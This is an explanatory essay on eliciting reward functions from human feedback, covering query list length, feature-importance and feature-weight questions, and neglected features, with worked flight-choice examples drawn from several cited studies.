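People who train AI systems on human feedback also have to decide how many options to show. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four texts written by a language model. They used four because a labeler has to read and understand the prompt before judging anything, and showing more options spreads that effort over more comparisons. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

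Agreement rates allow a rough estimate of error. Suppose two people have the same true favourite and err independently at the same rate, with their mistakes spread evenly. They agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake, so

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + \frac{e^2}{K-1}$$

For four options and 60% agreement, this gives an error rate of about 24%. Two recent studies measured agreement for pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, repeated the task three days later, and chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

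| Judgement | Options | Agreement | Implied error | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers choosing among model-written texts | 4 | 60% | 24% | 0.83 bits |
| Experts comparing research reports | 2 | 71.4% | 17% | 0.34 bits |
| The same people three days apart | 2 | 68% | 20% | 0.28 bits |

The table doesn't show that four options are better than two, because the tasks and the people differed. The calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, although two experts may want different things from a report. Differences between people can't explain the last row, where people disagreed with themselves. The illustrative error rate of 5% for a pair therefore looks too low, at least for text.

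A list of four can easily yield less information than a well-judged pair. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers on only 46% of the summaries and 38% of the texts that were supposed to sound positive. If the researchers erred 24% of the time, the labelers' error rates were about 44% and 56%, and their answers would provide only 0.31 and 0.12 bits, respectively.

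People are more likely to repeat a choice when they see a large difference between the options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, responses first rated "much" better were chosen again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those rated "slightly" better. Asking how strongly someone prefers an option therefore helps the system decide how far to trust her answer, without giving her more to read. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on current practice, describes five-point and eight-point scales for this purpose. A discrete query with two options could use a similar scale, with a higher β for a strong preference.

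*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test with robot behaviour. Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning gave feedback on short videos of a simulated one-legged robot. The goal was to move right, with height as a tiebreaker. In one session, participants compared two videos at a time. In the other, they saw a map of all the behaviours, selected two groups of videos and said which group was better. Each session allowed 21 minutes for feedback.

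Comparing groups produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs in the same time. Of those preferences, 10.8% were wrong when measured against the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% with pairs. The trained robots also had a higher average reward, 1043 against 648, although the researchers don't claim statistical significance with ten participants. The participants rated the group interface as more efficient but harder to use, and one of the best performers called it "more cognitively demanding".

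Collecting 86.7% more preferences doesn't mean collecting 86.7% more information. When someone ranks one group of four videos above another, the system draws four pairs from the two groups and records a preference for each, but the person has made only one judgement. In the researchers' simulations, when the number of preferences was held constant, groups selected by the system led to significantly worse robots than pairs did. Groups selected by a simulated user who explored the map did somewhat better than pairs, but the difference wasn't significant.

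The error rate may be lower because random misjudgements of single videos partly cancel out across a group. People may also have selected easier comparisons, since they found about a third of them by exploring the map. The result provides little evidence about longer lists, because participants saw many videos at once but still chose between two options.

In *K-Sort Arena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for showing several options, because people take in pictures faster than text and so can judge several at once. Their website ranks image and video generators by popular vote, and visitors can either pick the best of several outputs or rank them all. In simulations, the rankings settled 16.3 times faster than under Elo, a rating system based on pairwise contests. But simulated voters can't show how accuracy changes when real people have more pictures to compare. The system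 also used a smarter method for choosing match-ups and a different one for updating scores, so longer lists account for only part of the speedup.

The researchers also count a comparison of *K* outputs as *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons whose benefits add up. This overstates the information, because a visitor who says that A beats B and B beats C adds nothing by saying that A beats C. Ranking four outputs settles six pairs, but there are only 24 possible rankings, so the answer carries at most 4.6 bits rather than six.

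Other researchers keep the lists short without testing where the limit is. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) restricts its theory to small *K*, citing psychological research on how few items people can compare. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) searches pools of 20 to 40 model outputs by having users compare two at a time, on the grounds that picking the best from the whole pool becomes impractical as it grows.

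Longer lists do have an advantage when the answers come from people with different goals, because even unlimited pairs may not be enough to tell those goals apart. Suppose one member of a design team ranks three behaviours A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, and the system doesn't know who gave which answer. The answers on every pair will split evenly, as they would if everyone were guessing, but full rankings will show only two of the six possible orders.

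Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, used this fact to teach robots several reward functions at once. They build on a theorem that rankings of *K* trajectories are enough to separate *M* reward functions when

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

apart from exceptional cases and given unlimited data. For two reward functions, six trajectories are enough. Someone designing a reward function alone rarely needs this, though she might if her own priorities change from one situation to another.

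### When the options are reward functions

Respondents can scan a table of products by reading across the row for price and then the row for delivery time, which is how people in the eye-tracking study kept working as their lists grew. A designer can't scan videos of behaviour this way, because she has to watch each one from start to finish and remember it while she watches the next. In a pilot for *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), people ranking robot movements asked for a way to refer back to the ones they had already seen.

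Both differences suggest that lists of reward functions should be shorter than the lists recommended in the product studies. A respondent can ignore most of the column that a fifth product adds to a table, but a designer may have to watch the whole clip for a fifth reward function before she knows whether it matters. The system could offer some of the convenience of a table by printing feature values beside each clip, such as the journey time and the closest distance to a person.

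One reason to use longer lists is that the designer has to understand the training environment before she can judge any behaviour in it, much as the labelers had to read the prompt. If the environment is complicated and the clips are short, a second or third comparison takes her little extra effort.

How a system presents the options may matter more than how many there are. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, showing an idealised alignment score beside each option raised the success rate from 65% to 93%. If everyone is equally accurate, this increases the information in each answer about ninefold, from 0.07 to 0.63 bits, without changing the number of options.

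For designers who watch short clips, lists of three to five seem a reasonable start, with pairs for long clips or for behaviours that are hard to tell apart. Developers could check this choice with their own users by repeating some questions later and applying the agreement formula to the answers. Even with 75 repeated comparisons, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, sampling error alone leaves the implied error rate between about 12% and 31%. One designer is unlikely to answer that many questions twice, so developers would need to pool results from many designers.

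## Finding the features that matter before asking for weights

In the simulated flight task, every flight had 20 features. If the designer cares about only three of them, and the system has identified those three, eliciting her reward function is a much smaller problem.

Suppose there are 20 features and each weight has nine possible levels. Setting one weight takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so setting all 20 takes about 63 bits. If only three features matter, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, so identifying the right set takes about 10 bits. Setting those three weights takes about 10 more.

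| Features that matter, out of 20 | Bits to name them | Bits to set their weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 31.7 | 49.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

Experts comparing research reports gave an estimated 0.34 bits per answer. At that rate, 63 bits would take about 186 comparisons and 20 bits would take about 58. If the system doesn't know in advance how many features matter, learning the number adds at most 4.4 bits.

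The system can skip questions about the other 17 features without introducing error if their weights are zero or it already has them. If the weights are merely small, skipping them introduces some error. Seventeen ignored features worth 20 cents each could add up to $3.40, which is more than Alice would pay to avoid an overnight leg.

A feature-importance question asks which feature matters, or which one decided a choice, without asking for a number. Some papers call this a "feature query".

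### Asking which feature decided a choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) added a question about feature importance to ordinary comparisons. A person watches two simulated drives, picks the one she prefers, and then selects from a list the feature "most responsible for the difference in your preference".

To learn from that name, the system needs a likelihood. Let *wᵢ* be the true weight on feature *i* and *dᵢ* the difference between the two options on that feature. The probability that she names feature *f* is

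$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,|w_f\, d_f|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\,|w_i\, d_i|\big)}$$

People are likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and the options differ on it a lot. Basu and colleagues state the model with the absolute value around only the difference, which works when all the weights are positive. Alice's weights are negative, so that version would predict that she names the feature she cares about least. The version above follows the formula they use to estimate β from people's answers.

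Suppose Alice compares the seven-dollar flight with the eight-dollar one. The stop accounts for five dollars of the difference, the overnight leg for three and the price for one. At a β of 0.5, she has a 67% chance of naming stops, a 24% chance of naming overnight legs and a 9% chance of naming price.

Her choice of the seven-dollar flight shows only that she minds an overnight leg less than a stop plus an extra dollar. If she also names stops as the more important feature, and makes no mistakes, the system can infer that she minds an overnight leg less than a stop, but not how much she minds either one. A feature-importance question can rank the weights, but someone has to supply the numbers later.

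Sometimes the second answer adds no information. The six- and eight-dollar flights differ only in price and the overnight leg, and each feature favours a different flight. If Alice never errs and picks the eight-dollar flight, she has to name the overnight leg. But Basu and colleagues treat the errors in the two answers as independent. With two equally likely candidate rewards, one with the overnight penalty and one without, their model assigns 0.17 bits to the pair of answers and 0.09 to the choice alone. Someone who misjudges this trade-off would probably get both answers wrong, so one mistake could count twice, as with repeated questions.

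The driving task had seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, closeness to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, keeping to the right lane, and not reversing. The researchers generated 7,000 questions from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. Every drive was the best for some reward function, so each comparison was effectively a discrete query with two options.

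They first tested the method on simulated users with 20 different true rewards, asking each user up to 40 questions. Adding the feature-importance question lowered the system's regret and raised the probability it gave to the true reward, whether or not the users made mistakes.

In another test, the simulated users compared drives perfectly but varied in how well they named features. When they named features at random, the results were about as good as with comparisons alone, and at best they were about as good as with perfect answers. So in this test, bad feature answers wasted the extra question but did little other harm.

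### Do people compare better when they also name a feature?

To choose realistic error rates, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with a few real users and fitted β to their answers. β was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons that came with a feature-importance question. For a difference in reward that people would judge correctly 75% of the time at the lower value, they would choose correctly 98% of the time at the higher one.

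The researchers caution that the extra question may not have caused this effect, because the two sets of comparisons weren't the same. When the system was going to ask about features, it selected drives that differed on very few of them, because the answer would then be more useful. Those pairs may have been easier to judge. Users said that naming a feature helped them compare, rating that statement 6.0 out of 7 on average, but the pilot can't separate the two explanations.

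Either explanation would help someone designing questions. If easier pairs were responsible, the result supports the earlier suspicion that people judge badly when options differ on many features. In the simulation with imperfect users, the researchers followed the pilot and gave the two methods different reliabilities for comparisons, so part of the advantage there may come from better comparisons and not from the feature answers.

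Ten students then took part in the main study. Each answered 20 questions of each kind, and the system learned one reward function from each set of answers. The students watched drives from both reward functions in ten new traffic situations and chose the one they preferred in each. They chose the drive whose reward function was learned from feature-importance questions 74% of the time. They also rated those drives significantly higher on whether the car did what they wanted and whether they would like to ride in it.

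This is better evidence than a simulation, because the students judged the results by their own preferences. But the study equalized the number of questions without equalizing the effort of answering them. Students had to give two answers to each of the richer questions, so a fairer test might have included more of the plain comparisons.

The students could also skip the feature-importance question if they were unsure. In simulations with one true reward, allowing skips raised the probability assigned to rewards close to the true one from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions, averaged over 100 runs. Oddly, when the researchers had the system account for skips in planning its questions, that probability fell to 0.23.

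A more accurate model of the user should have improved the questions. Basu and colleagues suspect it didn't because they chose questions using volume removed, which estimates how much probability an answer will take away from the candidate rewards. This measure depends only on how evenly the system expects the answers to be spread, so a question that people answer at random gets the highest possible score. The second term in expected information gain prevents this failure, so the result may not carry over to a system that uses information gain. Until someone tests that, a developer can let designers skip questions without accounting for skips when choosing what to ask.

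### What people leave unsaid

When people explain a choice, they tend to mention only what mattered. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used this tendency to generate more training data. In their method, a person chooses between two options and describes the features that mattered. The system treats the features she didn't mention as irrelevant, swaps their values between the two options, and adds the altered pairs to its data with the same answer.

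If Alice picks the $7 flight over the $8 one because it has no stops, the system can swap the prices, the overnight legs or both to create three new comparisons, all with the nonstop flight as the winner. By her true reward, all three are correct. But if a stop cost her $3.50 instead of $5, she would make the same choice and give the same reason, and one of the three would be wrong. With the prices swapped, she would prefer the one-stop flight by 50 cents.

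Peng and colleagues used the cautious version of the method, which swaps only the values shown to Alice. They also describe a bolder version, in which an unmentioned feature is irrelevant whatever its value. Under that version, the same answer would imply that Alice wouldn't pay anything to avoid any overnight flight. The formula for feature-importance questions supports a much weaker conclusion. If the system initially assigns a 50% probability to her minding overnight legs, the answer "stops" lowers it to 45%.

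In simulations with mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour and smell, the researchers combined this method with questions about which mushroom was better on each feature. The combination learned faster than comparisons alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which fits the bit counts above. The researchers believe that most real preferences depend on few features, but they chose the number of relevant features in their experiments, so the results don't test this belief.

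In a second task, they had GPT-4, a language model, read people's written descriptions of flight preferences and mark which of eight features each description made relevant. The method still beat comparisons alone, even though the descriptions were messy.

They also ran a study with 36 people, split into three groups. The first group compared mushrooms. The second also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described what mattered. The reward functions learned from the third group were the most accurate. The second group took longer than the first and found it harder to express preferences, while the third did not differ significantly from the first in either respect.

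It is hard to see why describing features would make the whole task easier, since the third group had to do everything the second group did. With 12 people in each group, the difference may be due to who was in which group. The researchers had also given participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate scores. The study therefore shows only that people can report which features count when they are given the weights, and Alice might still forget overnight flights.

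### Using demonstrations to find neglected features

People's demonstrations to a robot often contain signs of what they neglected to teach. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, looked for these signs in how much each feature varies. For example, someone moving a robot arm that carries coffee across a table may keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at different distances. The cup's angle then varies little across the demonstrations, while the distance to the laptop varies a lot.

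How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators for each possible combination of attended features and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator did and didn't attend to it. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and infers which set of neglected features best explains them.

It still can't tell whether the person forgot about the laptop or didn't care. The model of demonstrations shows why:

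$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here φᵢ(ξ) is the value of feature *i* along the trajectory ξ. Each feature has its own βᵢ, which measures how much attention the person paid to it. The weight and the attention appear only as a product, so if the product is zero, you can't tell which of them is zero, even with more demonstrations of the same kind.

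The robot therefore has to ask, and in this first method it names the feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. In a test with twelve people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available behaviour. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it showed what it currently planned to do.

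The improvement was small and depended on how the system processed the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the system gave extra weight to what the new demonstrations showed about that feature. Without this adjustment, the reward got worse even with the explanation. When all three conditions used the adjustment, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the benefit seems to have come from giving the system information about what the person was attending to.

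After watching the robot's plan, participants often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn, even though they knew the full list of goals. Any method that relies on designers to spot missing features by watching behaviour may have the same problem.

### Turning the gaps into better questions

A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot sorts the features into three groups and starts with a different belief about each group.

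| Group | How the robot identifies it | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Varies little across demonstrations | What the demonstrations suggest |
| Underspecified | Relevant, but varies widely | No value favoured over any other |
| Irrelevant | A language model votes that it doesn't matter | Close to zero, more firmly if the vote is clearer |

To build this belief, the system fits a bell-shaped distribution to what it learned from the demonstrations. It leaves the part for well-taught features unchanged, flattens the part for underspecified ones, and centres the part for irrelevant ones on zero. It then chooses comparisons by expected information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the system tends to select trajectories that differ on those.

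The flattening step matters because neglected features leave misleading evidence. If someone moved the robot past people at random distances while concentrating on the cup, an ordinary system would infer that she doesn't mind it getting close to them. It would then use its first questions to correct that mistake.

The simulations used a robot arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated person had neglected one or two of the relevant ones. Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief led to rewards that scored an average of 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the person had neglected both the distance to people and where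 the utensil pointed.

A version that only pushed the irrelevant weights towards zero did better than the standard method but not as well as the full one. Much of the full method's gain therefore came from discarding misleading evidence about features that did matter, which a simple relevance filter would have kept.

Twelve people then answered comparisons in the coffee scene, ten for each of two neglected features. The researchers varied whether the system used the edited belief and whether it told people which feature to focus on. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Telling people which feature to focus on also made the comparisons easier to answer and lowered their reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

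These results show how much a correct diagnosis helps, but not how often the robot would make one, because the researchers gave the system the true sorting of features. They also told participants the goals and scored the results against a reward that matched those goals.

### Why the focus has to widen again

In the simulations, when the person had neglected one feature, a few questions directing attention to a single feature improved the learned reward. Further questions of this kind made it worse.

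Suppose a system tells Alice to think only about overnight legs. She picks the daytime flight every time, whether avoiding an overnight leg is worth 50 cents or 50 dollars to her. Her answers show that she prefers daytime flights, but not how much she would give up to get one. But the model allows for some mistakes, so her consistency raises its estimate of the weight.

Merker and colleagues limit the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to 1, so as one weight grows, the others have to shrink. If the weight on the neglected feature rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the greatest combined length left for the others falls from 0.95 to 0.44. The robot learns to avoid people but loses some of the weight it had placed on the laptop. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, because the instructions didn't say.

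After ten questions, the participants' answers still produced better rewards with the explanation, perhaps because real people don't ignore everything else when asked to focus. The researchers suggest widening the focus as the system learns but leave the timing to future work. A natural point to widen it is when the system is confident that a feature matters and in which direction. After that, the system needs questions that trade the feature off against others or ask for its weight directly.

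### Losing a feature that matters

All these methods save effort by setting features aside, and a system can set aside the wrong one. If it removes a relevant feature altogether, no later answer can bring it back, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. Keeping an irrelevant feature is much less serious, since the system needs only about 3.2 bits of information to learn that the feature's weight is zero.

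Suppose a system has dropped overnight legs from Alice's list of features. On the remaining features, the six- and eight-dollar flights differ only in price. If Alice picks the eight-dollar flight, the system can explain her choice only as a mistake or a preference for paying more. With the price weight fixed at −1 and β at 0.5, it predicts a 27% chance that she picks that flight, and a chance of about one in 700 that she does so five times in a row. Warning signs of a lost feature therefore include a weight with an implausible sign and a designer who seems careless about one kind of comparison but careful about the rest.

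The designer can cause the loss herself, as Alice did when she forgot about overnight flights. Asking for the "most responsible" feature also prevents a designer from mentioning the second most important one. A system should therefore treat an unmentioned feature as only slightly less likely to matter, and ask again about a different pair of options.

Language models can make the same mistake before the designer has answered any questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, GPT-5.2 labelled each feature as relevant or irrelevant, and the robot ignored the irrelevant ones from then on. The model was told to judge what a typical person would consider necessary, and to label a feature irrelevant if its importance was unclear. If a designer cared about an unusual feature, this step would probably remove it. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the features meant as distractions,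 such as the distance to an apple, didn't matter to the simulated person.

*Asking Smarter Questions* uses a softer filter. The system asks the model ten times about each feature and pulls the weight towards zero in proportion to the votes, so strong evidence can still move it. But ten votes from one model on one prompt will miss the same things. The system also has little reason to ask about a weight it estimates to be near zero. And when it tells people to focus on the underspecified features, it assumes that nothing else affects their answers, so those answers can't correct the filter.

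*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) compared hard and soft filtering. A language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which of 19 measurements of a robot's surroundings were relevant. The hard filter set the others to zero. The soft filter penalised the learned reward for depending on them, but still allowed this if the demonstrations supported it. With perfect labels, both filters did better than using the instruction without a filter. With the language model's labels, the soft filter still helped, but the hard filter did poorly, especially with more demonstrations.

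They also measured how good the labels were:

| Instruction | Share of marked measurements that were relevant | Share of relevant measurements that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying the instructions removed many irrelevant measurements, but the share of relevant ones that survived didn't improve and may have fallen slightly. That share matters most for a hard filter. A filter that kept each relevant feature 88% of the time, independently, would keep all three of a designer's features only 68% of the time.

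A system can also catch a missing feature by comparing its behaviour with what the person demonstrated. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the system starts with too few features, learns a reward and checks whether the resulting behaviour matches the demonstration. If it doesn't, a language model proposes one feature that would explain the difference and writes code to measure it, and the system learns the reward again.

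When the missing feature was the distance to a laptop, this method scored 0.90 out of 1 in tests with new destinations. Asking the language model for all the features at once scored 0.53 and tended to add many irrelevant ones. The advantage was smaller for the robot arm's other features. For the distance to a person, the scores were 0.66 and 0.54, and a version in which the language model also chose the weights did just as well, at 0.67.

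The researchers checked for a mismatch using the true set of features, which a real system doesn't have. A real system would need a person to say that something still looks wrong. Peng and colleagues also note that the method works only when the language model's assumptions match what the person wants, so it may also miss an unusual concern.

Keeping a few spare features requires little extra information by comparison. If a system keeps five features when it thinks three matter, the two spares add about 6.3 bits at nine levels each. The system can also show the designer the features it plans to drop and ask whether any matter. Alice would probably have recognized that "overnight" mattered if she had seen it on such a list. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people whether uncertain features matter before collecting more demonstrations, though they haven't tested this.

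## Asking for weights on a few features

A system with a short list of features that may matter still has to learn how much each one counts. In a feature-weight query, it asks for the weights of a few features at a time and keeps the other weights fixed.

### Building the question

Mindermann and colleagues build and use a feature-weight query in five steps.

1. The system tries each feature in turn as the free one. For each, it searches for values of all the other weights that make the expected information gain as high as possible. It keeps the feature that scores best, which will be one whose weight is uncertain and affects the behaviour.
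2. If the question is to have more free features, the system adds them one at a time in the same way, searching for new fixed weights at each attempt.
3. The designer sees the fixed weights, a slider for each free feature (the interface that the researchers suggest) and the resulting behaviour in the training environment.
4. She moves the sliders until the behaviour is the best she can get.
5. The system updates its belief with the likelihood formula. The denominator covers every setting she could have chosen.

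Choosing three free features out of 20 this way requires comparing 57 combinations instead of all 1,140. The shortcut can miss two features that are informative only together, just as a greedy list can miss the best pair of flights.

### Why the designer has to see the fixed weights

Suppose Alice's original list of three flights is the training environment. The system fixes the weight on price at −1 and asks her for the weight on overnight legs. The effect of her slider depends on the weight the system has given to stops.

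| Fixed weight on stops | Purchase at a low overnight penalty | Penalty at which the purchase switches | Purchase above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Six-dollar flight | 2 | Eight-dollar flight |
| −1.5 | Seven-dollar flight | 2.5 | Eight-dollar flight |
| −5 | Seven-dollar flight | 6 | Eight-dollar flight |

If Alice sets the overnight weight to −4, the assistant buys the daytime flight in the first two cases and an overnight flight in the third. Without knowing the fixed weights, she can't tell which kind of flight she is asking for.

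The fixed weights also set the units. If the system fixed price at −3 instead of −1, Alice's three-dollar trade-off would correspond to an overnight weight of −9. If she typed −3, meaning three dollars, and stops were at 0, the assistant would buy the six-dollar overnight flight, and the system would take that as evidence that she doesn't mind flying at night.

A system could instead ask for the trade-off between two features and leave the others out. Mindermann and colleagues decided against this because they wanted the designer to be able to answer every question by looking at behaviour, which depends on all the weights. They argue that people are much better at judging behaviour than at designing reward functions. The designer can also look at particular trajectories without worrying about what her weights would do in unusual situations.

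The fixed weights don't have to match what Alice wants. As in the discrete query, a weight of 0 on stops means that no answer she can give leads to her favourite flight. She might reasonably think the 0 is a mistake, so the interface should explain that the fixed weights are part of the question and that the system isn't proposing to use them.

### Searching for informative fixed weights

Suppose the system assigns probability 1 to a stop costing Alice five dollars, and probability 1/2 each to an overnight penalty of three dollars and to no penalty. β is 0.5, and her slider has nine positions, spread evenly from −9 to 9. If the system fixes the weight on stops at 0, the expected information gain is 0.090 bits. If it fixes the weight at −5, Alice's true weight, the gain is only 0.011 bits.

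With 20 features and one slider, the system has to choose 19 fixed weights, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Mindermann and colleagues use gradient descent, which measures how the score changes when each weight changes slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the score.

This doesn't work with an ordinary planner. In the flight example, the gain is 0.090 bits for any weight on stops above −1, because the slider always offers the same two flights. Just below −1, the seven-dollar flight replaces the six-dollar one and the gain drops to about 0.03. A small change in either direction from −5 makes no difference to the gain, so a search that started there would have no basis for choosing a direction.

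The researchers therefore plan with soft value iteration. Ordinary value iteration calculates how good each situation is by repeatedly looking one step ahead and having the system take the best action. The soft version has the system usually take the best action but sometimes take others, more often when they are nearly as good, so small changes in the weights produce small changes in behaviour.

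The flight task has only one step, so soft planning gives each flight a probability of being bought. Suppose the overnight weight is −2.25. At the temperature used in the simulations, which controls how often the planner takes second-best actions, the assistant buys the seven-dollar flight 5% of the time if stops have a weight of 0 and 12% of the time if they have a weight of −0.5. The search can now detect a half-unit change in the weight on stops.

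Gradient descent can still get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away. To reduce this risk, the system first tries 20 random sets of fixed weights and starts from the best, which improved the results considerably. Random search also worked reasonably well without gradient descent, so a developer can use the method with a planner that isn't differentiable, meaning one for which the system can't calculate how small changes in the weights affect the output.

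### A slider is a structured list

A feature-weight query is a discrete query whose options differ in only a few weights, the free weights. The system allows only certain values for each free weight because it needs a finite number of options to compute the expected information gain exactly.

| Free features | Values for each | Candidate reward functions | Most bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
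| 1 | 9 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 4.8 |

The system uses fewer values per feature when more features are free, because the combinations multiply. Nine values for each of three features would make 729 reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues found little benefit in using more values. This limit applies only while the system is choosing its question, and the designer's sliders can move in finer steps.

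Few designers would read a list of 27 reward functions, but three sliders with three positions each cover the same number and are easy to understand. If the positions are −9, 0 and 9, the designer uses each slider to choose whether the system should avoid the feature, ignore it or seek it out. The researchers say that this structure lets a system ask about hundreds of reward functions in one question without overwhelming the designer. However, they only ran simulations, in which each question covered at most 27 reward functions and no people gave answers.

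Many reward functions can lead to the same outcome, so the designer may have far less to choose between than their number suggests. When stops have a weight of 0, four of the nine positions on Alice's slider lead to the eight-dollar flight and five lead to the six-dollar one. Asking her to set the slider gains 0.090 bits, slightly less than the 0.093 bits from asking her to choose between two reward functions that lead to those flights.

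The duplicates also distort the update a little. In the original example, Alice's choice of the daytime flight from a list of two raised the probability that she minds overnight legs from 0.39 to 0.60. The same choice raises it to 0.62 with a nine-position slider and to 0.65 with a three-position slider. The choice formula treats every position as a separate option, so a designer picking at random would land on the daytime flight half the time with the list but only a third of the time with the three-position slider. A system could avoid this by merging positions that lead to the same behaviour.

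### What the designer's number adds

Suppose Alice makes no mistakes and judges the weights only by which flight they select. With the weight on stops set to 0, any overnight penalty above 2 gets her the daytime flight, so she has no reason to prefer 3 to 2.1 or 9. From her answer we can distinguish only as many cases as there are different behaviours, which is two in this example.

However many flights are on the list, moving this slider can make the assistant switch flights at most once. The overnight feature is either present or absent, so the assistant is choosing between the best overnight flight and the best daytime flight according to the fixed weights. A feature with many possible values, such as hours spent waiting, can produce more switches. Even then, each flight is the best choice over at most one unbroken stretch of the slider, because its total reward changes at a constant rate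 as the weight changes.

If Alice reports her own trade-off instead, the system can learn much more. Suppose it initially treats her overnight penalty as equally likely to be anywhere from zero to nine dollars. Her choice of the daytime flight rules out penalties below two dollars, which provides 0.4 bits of information. If she says "three dollars" and the system can assume that is within 50 cents of her true penalty, it gains 3.2 bits.

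The difference would affect her next purchase if a daytime flight cost four dollars more than an overnight one. After seeing only her choice of flight, the system would estimate her penalty at 5.5 dollars, the middle of the remaining range. It would buy the daytime flight, and she would lose one dollar. If it used the penalty she stated, it would correctly buy the overnight flight.

Mindermann and colleagues let the designer set weights directly with sliders if she prefers, but their update still uses only the resulting behaviour. This lets the sliders show simple features while the system learns a more complicated reward function, which may not contain any of the weights she sets, but it also discards what she knows about her own trade-offs.

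Taking every slider position literally would be risky, though. If Alice judges by behaviour, she might push the overnight slider to −9 because she likes the resulting flight. A system that took this weight literally would then pay seven dollars extra for a daytime flight, four dollars more than it is worth to her. Soft planning even encourages extreme weights, because the assistant sometimes buys its second choice and a more extreme weight makes the daytime flight more likely. With stops at 0, Alice's average true reward is −13.07 if she enters her true weight of −3 and −13.00 if she enters −9.

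The two ways of answering can also conflict. When the weight on stops is −1.5, Alice's true overnight weight of −3 selects the eight-dollar flight, although she would rather have the seven-dollar one. If she judges by the flights, she should enter a penalty below 2.5. If she reports her true trade-off, the system will treat her answer as a mistake or as evidence that she minds stops less than she does. The system therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of answer, perhaps by asking for the trade-off separately. It also needs an estimate of how accurately people state such numbers.

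The system can also learn more from the slider by showing its effect in several environments. Suppose Alice sees a second list beside the first, where the daytime flight costs four dollars more than an otherwise identical overnight flight. She wants the daytime flight on the first list and the overnight flight on the second, so she has to set the penalty between 2 and 4. The system can learn this range from her choice of flights, without relying on the number she sets.

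In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tested several environments with discrete queries and simulated answers. With one environment, regret was close to zero after about 50 questions, but the system never completely identified the true reward function. With ten environments per batch, the system identified it completely after one question. The simulated designer answered that question separately for each environment, so a person would have had to make ten choices.

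Tasks with many steps can have far more behaviours than anyone could tell apart. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, studied policies that are optimal for at least one plausible reward function. In small random problems, the worst possible loss from using only a limited set of these policies fell to well under 1% of its initial value with 500 policies, and to nearly 0.1% with about 2,000. A finely adjustable slider in such a task could produce many different policies, but most of the differences between them would matter very little to the designer.

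### Asking whether a reward is at least some amount

An older kind of question is also about numbers but needs only a yes or no. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the system knows upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each situation. In a bound query, the system asks whether one of these rewards is at least *b*, the midpoint between its bounds, so either answer halves the range.

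The system decides what to do, and what to ask about, using minimax regret. For each policy, it finds the plausible reward function under which that policy would lose the most compared with the best alternative. It then picks the policy whose worst loss is smallest:

$$\text{MMR} = \min_{f}\ \max_{r}\ \max_{g}\ \big[V_r(g) - V_r(f)\big]$$

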